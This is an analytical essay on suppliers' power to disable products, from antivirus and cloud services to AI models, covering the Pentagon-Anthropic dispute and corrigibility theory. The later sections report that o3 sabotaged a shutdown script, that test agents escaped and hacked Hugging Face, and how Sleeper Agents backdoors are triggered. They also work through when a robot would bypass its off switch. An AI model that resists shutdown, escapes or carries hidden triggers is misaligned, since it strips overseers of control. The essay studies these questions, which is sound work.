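Antivirus software is harder to vouch for than a base station, because it can read almost everything on a computer and its maker updates it constantly. In September 2017 the US government told federal agencies to stop using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. A month later Kaspersky promised an independent review of its source code and three "transparency centers" where outsiders could examine the code, as Fortune (2017) reported.

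Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors could read the source code, the updates and the virus detection rules, but could not change anything, according to Tech Economy's *Kaspersky opens three new transparency centers* (2022). The company also moved the processing of suspicious files from customers in Europe, North America and much of Asia to Switzerland. It advertises a study that ranked it highest of 14 security companies for transparency and accountability.

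Kaspersky's attempts to reassure buyers did not change where it wrote its software or whose laws it had to obey. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to replace Kaspersky's products. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce banned their sale to Americans. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) notes that Kaspersky did not dispute its duty to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Kaspersky had offered to change its American operations and staffing, but employees in Russia would still have had access to the systems. It also pointed to its internal rules on data, which its managers could change at any time.

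The department objected to what Russia could make Kaspersky do in future, and Kaspersky could not resolve that objection by showing that its code was clean. It had opened a centre in Massachusetts only two years earlier. It now lists centres in 13 cities, including Riyadh, Bogotá and Kigali, but none in the United States. Openness may reassure customers in countries that have no dispute with Russia, though many of those customers might have bought the software anyway.

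The American ban also made Kaspersky's antivirus software useless to existing customers, because without updates it would soon miss new threats. New sales had to stop on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September, according to International Trade Insights. Shortly before the September deadline, some American customers found that the program had removed itself and installed another company's product, UltraAV, without asking them. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change and meant to keep them protected. But it could have installed almost anything the same way, and American officials had feared that power.

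### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft's European customers worry more about an order from Washington to cut them off than about a backdoor. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend services.

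The promise to sue makes an order more troublesome to issue, but Microsoft could keep the promise and still cut off its customers. It would normally have to obey the order during the case unless a judge put the order on hold, and it might lose. Even if Microsoft won, the law could then change. In 2016 it won an appeal against an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland, but in 2018 Congress passed a law confirming that such warrants could reach data abroad, and the Supreme Court dropped the case. Microsoft counts the new law as a success because it also gave companies a right to object to some demands.

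Microsoft also put its European data centres under a board made up entirely of European nationals. But according to a Microsoft brochure, the company's Irish subsidiary employs the board members, so they still work for a company that the American parent controls. Borghem (2025) argues in *Analysis of Microsoft’s new “European digital commitments”* that the promises look like meaningful action but leave the real problems unsolved. He works for Cleura, a European competitor, but the text of the commitments supports him on the risk of an American order.

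Two weeks after the announcement, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account. The United States had imposed sanctions on him in February over the court's investigation of Israel. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. This leaves unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect its other services, but in either case a European customer's official lost his email because of American sanctions.

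The new commitments might not have helped Khan, because they concern orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe and the sanctions targeted one man. The court is also neither a national government nor part of the European Commission. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package of open-source programs.

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. His answer was about disclosing data, but the same problem applies to suspending services, because a subsidiary cannot promise that its parent will disobey American law.

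Governments outside the United States can also lead Microsoft to cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its access within days. The quick reversal suggests that Microsoft had some discretion and had at first chosen the more cautious reading of its duties.

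### Clouds, keys and code outside the supplier's control

A supplier can reassure buyers more convincingly by giving up some of its power to stop the service. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a company that offers Microsoft's cloud software from data centres under French control. Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, is building a similar service for the German public sector. An American order to Microsoft would not directly bind Bleu or Delos. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is less independent because Amazon still owns it, although its staff live in the EU and have access to a copy of the source code.

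Some cloud systems also run without any connection to the supplier. In 2025, the German armed forces' IT company and NATO agreed to use a version of Google's cloud that is cut off from Google and the internet. Google could not send it a command to stop, but the customer would still need updates and replacement parts.

A supplier that never has the encryption key cannot read the customer's data, even if ordered to, but it can still stop the service. The customer also has to keep the key somewhere it can reach during a suspension. Microsoft offers to store customers' keys in Azure Key Vault, its own service, so a customer with no other copy could lose the key and the service together.

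Under a code escrow agreement, an independent party holds the supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. Microsoft's Swiss copy applies the same idea to a government order. HCSEC's experience suggests that the code alone may have little immediate use. Its inspectors took about seven years to match one Huawei product to its source code, mainly because they lacked the complete code and tools for most of that time. A buyer should therefore have someone rebuild and run the software regularly, before an emergency. The NCSC also points out that American export rules apply to American technology throughout foreign supply chains, so a European partner might need Washington's permission to use the code in Switzerland. Those rules mostly exempt published open-source software, which is an advantage of the court's choice.

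A vendor's agreement to allow a second supplier may not last. IBM wanted two suppliers for the processors in its personal computers, and in 1982 Intel agreed to share designs with AMD. By 1985, so much software ran on Intel's processors that the company no longer needed to reassure buyers, and when it launched its 386 processor that year, it refused to share the design. AMD won damages in arbitration but could not sell its own version until 1991.

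No government is publicly known to have ordered an American supplier to shut down a whole European cloud, so the following table is a judgement about what would probably happen.

| Arrangement | On the day of the order | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Customer holds the keys to a normal cloud | The service stops, but the data stay private | The customer has had to move elsewhere |
| Local company runs the supplier's software | The service continues | Missing security updates make it risky |
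| Cloud with no connection to the supplier | The service continues, unless a licence expires | Repairs and updates are the main problem |
| Code in escrow | Little help | A replacement service, if engineers can run it and the law allows |
| Independent second supplier already in use | The customer moves its work | Little lasting harm |

### Sharing control of the switch

The supplier and buyer can also share control, so that neither can act alone. Microsoft's "lockbox" lets customers review and approve requests by Microsoft staff to see their data. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that employees living in Europe would supervise remote access to its European systems and record it in a log designed to reveal tampering. These measures limit access to data, but they don't let the customer veto a suspension of the service, and a log can only show afterwards who suspended it.

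Requiring joint approval protects a buyer from disablement only if the approval is needed to stop the product, not to keep it running. From 1959 to 1963 Britain had American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key, so either country could disable the missiles by refusing. The proposed licences for AI chips would create the same problem if several governments had to sign every licence, because any one of them could disable the chips by refusing to sign.

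The internet's address system comes closer to the arrangement a wary buyer would want. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the system, to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused, saying that it had no power to do so alone and had to stay neutral. ICANN also shares control of the master key that lets computers check addresses. At each of the two sites that hold the key, at least three of seven trusted outsiders must help to unlock it. Both sites are in the United States, however, and the arrangement has not been tested in the hardest case, an order from the American government.

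A compulsory delay gives users time to object or leave before a change takes effect. Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain, requires several days of voting and waiting before anyone can alter its software. In September 2021 a faulty update began paying some users tens of millions of dollars too much, and the delay kept the developers from quickly stopping it. A supplier that agreed to wait before disabling a product would face a similar problem if thieves or attackers had taken control of the product.

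Owners can already override remote disabling in some cheaper products. Nevada requires car lenders to provide an emergency restart, and Deere must let farmers reset locks for repairs. For AI chips, researchers have proposed shared control, in which the hardware's rules could change only with the consent of several countries, but no manufacturer sells such hardware.

### Which measures kept customers

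Microsoft has kept most of its European customers, but this may have little to do with its promises, because moving thousands of employees to other software is expensive and slow. Some public bodies have moved anyway. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided to leave Microsoft's office software in 2024, before the company made its commitments, and finished moving more than 40,000 email accounts in October 2025. The success of locally run clouds would be better evidence that buyers can be reassured, since those customers choose to keep Microsoft's software under an arrangement that limits the company's control.

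Huawei and Kaspersky opened their code to outsiders and still lost customers when relations between governments worsened. Inspection gave Britain useful warnings about bad software, but nobody could use it to predict what the Chinese, Russian or American governments would do. Separating a product from its supplier should be more reliable because it depends less on the supplier's good behaviour. But nobody can be sure how strong the separation is until a government tries to break it, and any version that still relies on the supplier's updates will weaken with time.

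A bare denial does not remove any power the supplier has, and it gives the buyer nothing to check. Crypto AG dismissed accurate reports as made up, and Juniper gave its customers a false assurance about Dual EC, whether or not it knew it was false. An honest supplier would have said much the same. Nvidia's denial of a kill switch has the same weakness. Anthropic's sworn statement that it could not shut down its models on American military networks is somewhat stronger, because lying to a court is a crime.

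## Cut-offs of deployed AI and how customers responded

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gave its sworn denial during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had claimed that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. In the same year, Anthropic withdrew two other models from all its customers because of a government order, and users of a popular programming tool nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of a dispute between companies.

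### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the relationship broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

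These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Even so, the Pentagon did not want to ask a company for permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

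On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was dangerous. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions, as though Claude were indispensable.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, though the government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

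### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael had written a four-page memo to justify the designation, warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon said Anthropic might do so if it felt the military was crossing the company's "red lines". In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called such interference "reasonably likely".

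Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, replied that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. He said Anthropic also cannot send Claude small updates, as a phone maker can with its software, so it has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

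This denial covers only the copies on military systems. Most of Anthropic's customers use hosted models, which the company can withdraw at any time. The Pentagon was more like someone running an open-weight model. Without new versions, its model would eventually fall behind, but it would keep working.

At a hearing on 24 March, Judge Rita Lin asked why anyone would suspect that a company might "build in a kill switch" because it had raised questions about how its product was used. S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic had no control over Claude after deployment. He also conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way. Michael signed a second declaration the same day, which discussed only the risk from updates and no longer mentioned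 a shutdown during an operation. The Pentagon later told the court that it feared Anthropic would deliver a poisoned model, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

A poisoned model is harder to rule out than a remote switch. Testers give a new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. A model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger, like the Polish train with the date check, could pass these tests. In *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

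However, any AI supplier could in principle do this. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's conduct in the negotiations and public criticism.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Lin, who sits in San Francisco, suspended the first in March and struck it down on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

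| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Main finding | The Pentagon had no basis for expecting covert sabotage | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it was a dispute over contract terms |
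| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

Judge Gregory Katsas of the Washington court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The court did not find that Anthropic had a remote switch. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

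The refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude are already there when a customer receives the model, though Anthropic is open about training them. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US government's public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to do the work. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

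Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) goes further and argues that the government could now treat a software company as a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who do not pay or send them updates. No court has tested this lawyer's prediction, but most modern software gives its vendor both powers.

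The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the Pentagon in the Washington case. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. European critics of the F-35 make much the same argument about the United States.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit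 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

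### What the Pentagon and other customers did

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's announcement because they were ordered to. Anthropic's private customers had more choice. More than 100 businesses contacted the company with doubts about what being associated with it would mean for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

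Anthropic estimated in court that the full restrictions could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. These customers appear to have feared losing government business if they kept Claude, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether they feared that Anthropic would disable it. Investors stayed with the company. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, according to National Law Review.

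The government's behaviour also casts doubt on its stated fear. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April there were reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model offered for cyber defence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered this inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

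The acceptance condition allows a different explanation, since a buyer may fear a supplier and still want its product if no rival is as good. That could explain the government's interest in Mythos. It does not explain why a contract change would have satisfied the Pentagon, because a company willing to poison its model could sign the contract and poison the model anyway. The email makes more sense if the Pentagon mainly wanted Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

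### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic never cut off the Pentagon's access to Claude, but it did cut off customers of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using them, citing concern about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. It began restoring access on 1 July.

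An order based on nationality is difficult to apply selectively, because an AI company may know which business pays for an account but seldom knows the citizenship of every employee who uses it. The surest way to comply is to switch off the whole service, so even an American company with no foreign staff could lose access to a model because of a rule aimed at foreign nationals.

The customers had not caused the suspension and could not end it. The African phone company MTN was in a similar position when the US government cut off ZTE, except that MTN's equipment kept running. Customers who had already connected their software to a second developer's model could switch to it, while the others had to find and test a replacement.

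In a July cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the United States had a "magic button". This could be true in the same sense as the Pentagon's statement that the F-35 has no kill switch, but the government does not need its own button if it can give orders to the company that has one. A foreign buyer would learn more from a commitment about when Washington may issue such orders, how much notice it must give and who can appeal.

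### Measuring the effect on customers

A suspension of less than three weeks may end before a large company has approved a new supplier. Its immediate effects are easier to measure. An earlier interruption began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their work on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In their first analysis, covering more than 8,000 people, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that interest in tools for getting around the block increased.

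A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 people, complicates this result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it. A company that has since built an AI model into its customer service or software would probably have more trouble with a cut-off than a programmer who occasionally used a chatbot for help.

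The longer-term response is harder to isolate, because many customers were already reducing their dependence on American AI companies. By late 2025 open-weight models handled roughly a third of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Price and the improving quality of Chinese models can explain much of that share. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a law to expand European cloud and AI capacity, and that September ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French AI developer. A European company that adopted a Mistral model in the summer of 2026 may therefore have been reacting to the suspension or carrying out an older plan.

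Researchers could separate the two by comparing companies that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 before 12 June with similar companies that relied on another American developer. If the first group moved faster towards open-weight or European models afterwards, losing access was probably the reason. If both moved equally fast, the suspension may have had little effect, or it may have frightened both groups.

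Opinion surveys cannot settle how customers responded to the suspension. BCG, a consulting firm, and Statista, a data company, surveyed people before it happened, so their results can serve only as a baseline. Proton, a Swiss company, has also published survey results on dependence, but it sells a European alternative to American AI assistants and benefits if customers are worried.

Surveys also tend to record more worry than action. In 2025 Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed about 600 companies on cloud computing, which most of them need in order to use hosted AI. Nearly four in five thought Germany depended too heavily on American cloud providers. About half of those using the cloud said the new American government's policies forced them to rethink their strategy, but a company that rethinks its strategy may still decide to keep its current provider. It would be more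 useful to ask companies whether they have paid for a second supplier and how long switching would take.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

An AI company may also withdraw a model for business reasons, without a government order. Cursor is a program for writing code with AI models from several companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX finished buying it for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

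OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives distrust of the new owner as the reason for cancelling its contract with Cursor. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms by training its own models on the output of OpenAI's models. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks, but said it would supply no new models during that period.

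OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because SpaceX now sells competing models. Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI. But Musk's admission makes OpenAI's stated reason more credible than an unsupported security claim would be.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of users' traffic. Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and that average could include developers who used only OpenAI's models. If the figure is right, though, most users could have kept working much as before.

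Cursor users who wanted to keep OpenAI's models had two options, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI account, which meant paying separately and losing some functions, including automatic code completion, or they could install OpenAI's programming assistant inside Cursor. OpenAI was therefore ending its arrangement with Cursor's owner while still giving Cursor's users a way to use its models.

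Other suppliers were ready to replace OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic may have had another reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. If so, each company could do the other considerable harm, which makes a sudden withdrawal by either less likely.

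Anthropic had been less accommodating in a similar case in June 2025, when it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor. Windsurf's chief executive said he got less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to find capacity through other providers and restrict some users' access to Claude. The OpenAI deal fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. Windsurf's customers had no part in the takeover talks and could not have foreseen the cut-off from their own dealings with either company.

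OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor as Grok Build. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement gives OpenAI stronger protection against misuse of its models and their output. Grok Build gets the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

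This sequence looks like hold-up, because OpenAI threatened to withdraw something its customer used and then obtained better terms. But SpaceX also gained, and since neither company disclosed the price, outsiders cannot tell which conceded more. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase, but nothing confirms either motive.

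SpaceX already had its own models when it bought Cursor, and owning both sides of a relationship is the classic remedy for hold-up. But the purchase put Cursor's access to other suppliers at risk, because Cursor had been a neutral customer and was now part of a competitor. SpaceX still made a deal with OpenAI rather than rely on its own models or Anthropic's. Cursor had attracted developers partly by letting them choose among competing models, so even a supplier with 5 percent of the traffic was worth keeping.

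## Where the comparison with AI shutdown holds and where it fails

OpenAI never left Cursor, but its announcement reminded Cursor's users that an AI supplier can withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to them. Some customers might therefore prefer a supplier without that power. But a developer needs to be able to switch its model off if it finds a dangerous fault. If customers penalised developers for keeping that ability, competition would push developers to give it up.

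### The argument by analogy

The worry comes from comparing AI with older products:

1. Buyers penalise suppliers that can disable what they have sold.
2. Developer-side shutdown, in which an AI developer ends or suspends a model's operation for customers, is a power of this kind.
3. Developers that keep the power will therefore lose customers to developers that do not.

Buyers penalise suppliers for remote disable features only under some conditions. Australia excluded Huawei when its operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia, and BMW's customers turned down a subscription they could easily do without. But none of the F-35's main buyers cancelled a signed contract, and the remote lock used to secure the Ugandan loans deterred few borrowers.

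A developer's ability to shut down a deployed model from its own side is a remote disable feature, and no developer can offer a hosted model without it. The comparison fails for the copies of Claude on military networks, which Anthropic could not reach after delivery and so could not shut down remotely.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that customers can find a good enough rival without a remote off switch. A customer who moves from OpenAI's hosted models to Anthropic's only changes which company can shut off the model it uses. That may be sensible if the customer trusts Anthropic more, but customers reward a developer for giving up the power to shut off a model only when they move to one they run themselves.

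### Corrigibility and two kinds of off switch

Discussions of AI shutdown often merge three things. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition not to resist when those responsible for it try to correct it, change it or shut it down. A developer's power to withdraw access depends on where the model runs and what the contract allows. A customer's power to stop a system depends on whether its staff can reach the servers, cancel the system's passwords or stop sending it work.

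A system can have any one of these without the other two, as these invented examples show.

| System | Is it corrigible? | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the customer stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that accepts shutdown, on a server the customer is locked out of | Yes | No | No |
| Hosted agent that resists commands to stop, in a service only the developer controls | No | Yes, by cutting off its servers | No |
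| Open-weight agent that resists commands to stop, on the customer's own machines | No | No | Yes, by cutting the power |

The product cases are mainly relevant to the developer's power to withdraw access. Farmers' complaints are not evidence about corrigibility, because a tractor has no disposition to accept or resist shutdown. Buyers also did not object to having an off switch of their own. Phone owners wanted one, and the farmers who sued Deere wanted more control over their machines. A company might therefore refuse a model that its developer can withdraw, but pay extra for one that reliably stops when the company's own staff tell it to.

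### The off-switch game

Corrigibility is hard to guarantee because an agent can seldom achieve its goal after someone switches it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and co-authors looked for a way to give such an agent a shutdown button without otherwise changing its behaviour. An agent that values shutdown less than carrying on has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and one that values shutdown more has a reason to press it itself. They tried to make the agent value the two equally, but an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, and they left the problem unsolved.

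Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach. Their game has a human and a robot that tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which gives *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives *U*, or switches it off, which gives 0.

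Suppose, with invented numbers, that *U* has a 70 percent chance of being 40 and a 30 percent chance of being −60. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always chooses correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

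The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 28 − 46*e*, so the robot should wait only if the human errs less than about 39 percent of the time. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance of the good outcome at 99 percent, it should bypass a human who errs more than about 1.5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

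*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot would defer to the human so often that it would be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send messages to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie.

None of this work models a market, but it suggests that customers should want corrigible systems. In the example, giving a sensible user a working off switch raises the average value of the robot's work from 10 to 28.

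That benefit disappears if whoever holds the switch presses it for reasons unrelated to the robot's behavior, because the shutdown is then effectively random for the robot. A random shutdown one time in ten would lower the value of the robot's work from 10 to 9. Similarly, a customer might welcome a supplier's switch if it expected the supplier to use it only when the model was causing harm, but it has no reason to if it expects to be cut off over a trade dispute.

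The game also has only one human, whereas a deployed model has a developer and a customer who may disagree. If the model defers to its developer over its customer, the developer has some of the power a remote switch would give it, even when the model runs on the customer's hardware. The Washington court had a similar fear, that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised work.

### How AI differs from the earlier products

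Deere interfered with tractors that farmers owned, but a customer of a hosted model buys a service and knows that services can end, which should lower resistance. The usual contract terms may still surprise customers. Solicitors Journal (2026) describes research at Queen Mary University of London on the main AI vendors' standard terms, which found that many vendors can end the contract whenever they like. Vendors also often treat a government order as an event beyond their control, which excuses them from providing the service, though the customer must usually still pay. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a right to leave without penalty, or a lower fee if they have to use a weaker model.

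A developer cannot recall weights that customers have already downloaded, even if the model proves dangerous. These customers have little reason to fear the developer, so their resistance should be low. A carmaker that recalls a faulty car can count on most owners wanting the repair, but a criminal using an AI model would ignore a recall.

A faulty AI system can also harm people who never bought it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Miller recounts in *Cyber security*. The acceptance condition omits the benefit of a quick shutdown to such victims, because *b* includes only the buyer's gains. Customers may therefore reject a switch that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The closest parallel among the earlier products is a tractor's limp mode, which protects other people's air and which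 few farmers would choose to pay for.

Unlike a fighter jet or a bus, an AI agent might act to avoid shutdown. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests, so they do not show how often a deployed system would behave this way. But a customer that doubts that its own off switch will work has a reason to want the developer to have one too, which lowers the customer's resistance to remote shutdown. The developer's switch would be less useful if the agent could copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

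Finally, a customer with a tested alternative can replace a hosted model within hours, while an air force needs years to replace its jets. Quick replacement reduces *L*, so customers have less reason to fear any one supplier's off switch, but it also lets customers who do object leave easily. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers that planning for substitution often protects a client better than any clause in the contract. This protection fails if one government's order covers every substitute.

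### Three kinds of deployment

Whether the acceptance condition, *b + d ≥ qL + r*, holds can depend on where the model runs. For example, a European company might be choosing between a hosted American assistant and an open-weight model on its own servers. The numbers are invented, with amounts in thousands of euros a year. Here *b* is the value to the company of the developer being able to stop a faulty version quickly.

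| Company's situation | b | d | q | L | r | b + d | qL + r | Hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tested replacement | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 10 | 210 | 260 | Reject |
| Replacement ready | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 400 | 10 | 210 | 30 | Accept |
| Replacement ready, and the open-weight model is almost as good | 10 | 15 | 0.05 | 400 | 10 | 25 | 30 | Reject |

Preparing a replacement reverses the company's decision, even though the developer has the same power as before. But if the open-weight model is almost as good, a small expected loss will make the company leave.

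Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, writes that Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as American ones and are much cheaper to run. If he is right, *d* is already small or negative for many customers. According to Solicitors Journal, open models are several months behind, so *d* should remain larger for work that needs the most capable model available.

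The chance of a remote shutdown is close to zero for a model on a classified network if the developer really has no connection to it. The ministry still depends on the developer for new versions, so the developer could demand concessions before delivering the next one, and *r* may be large. A new version could also contain hidden faults. The ministry can limit both risks by keeping the old version in service while it tests the new one. The ministry has good reason to accept the model as long as *d* is large.

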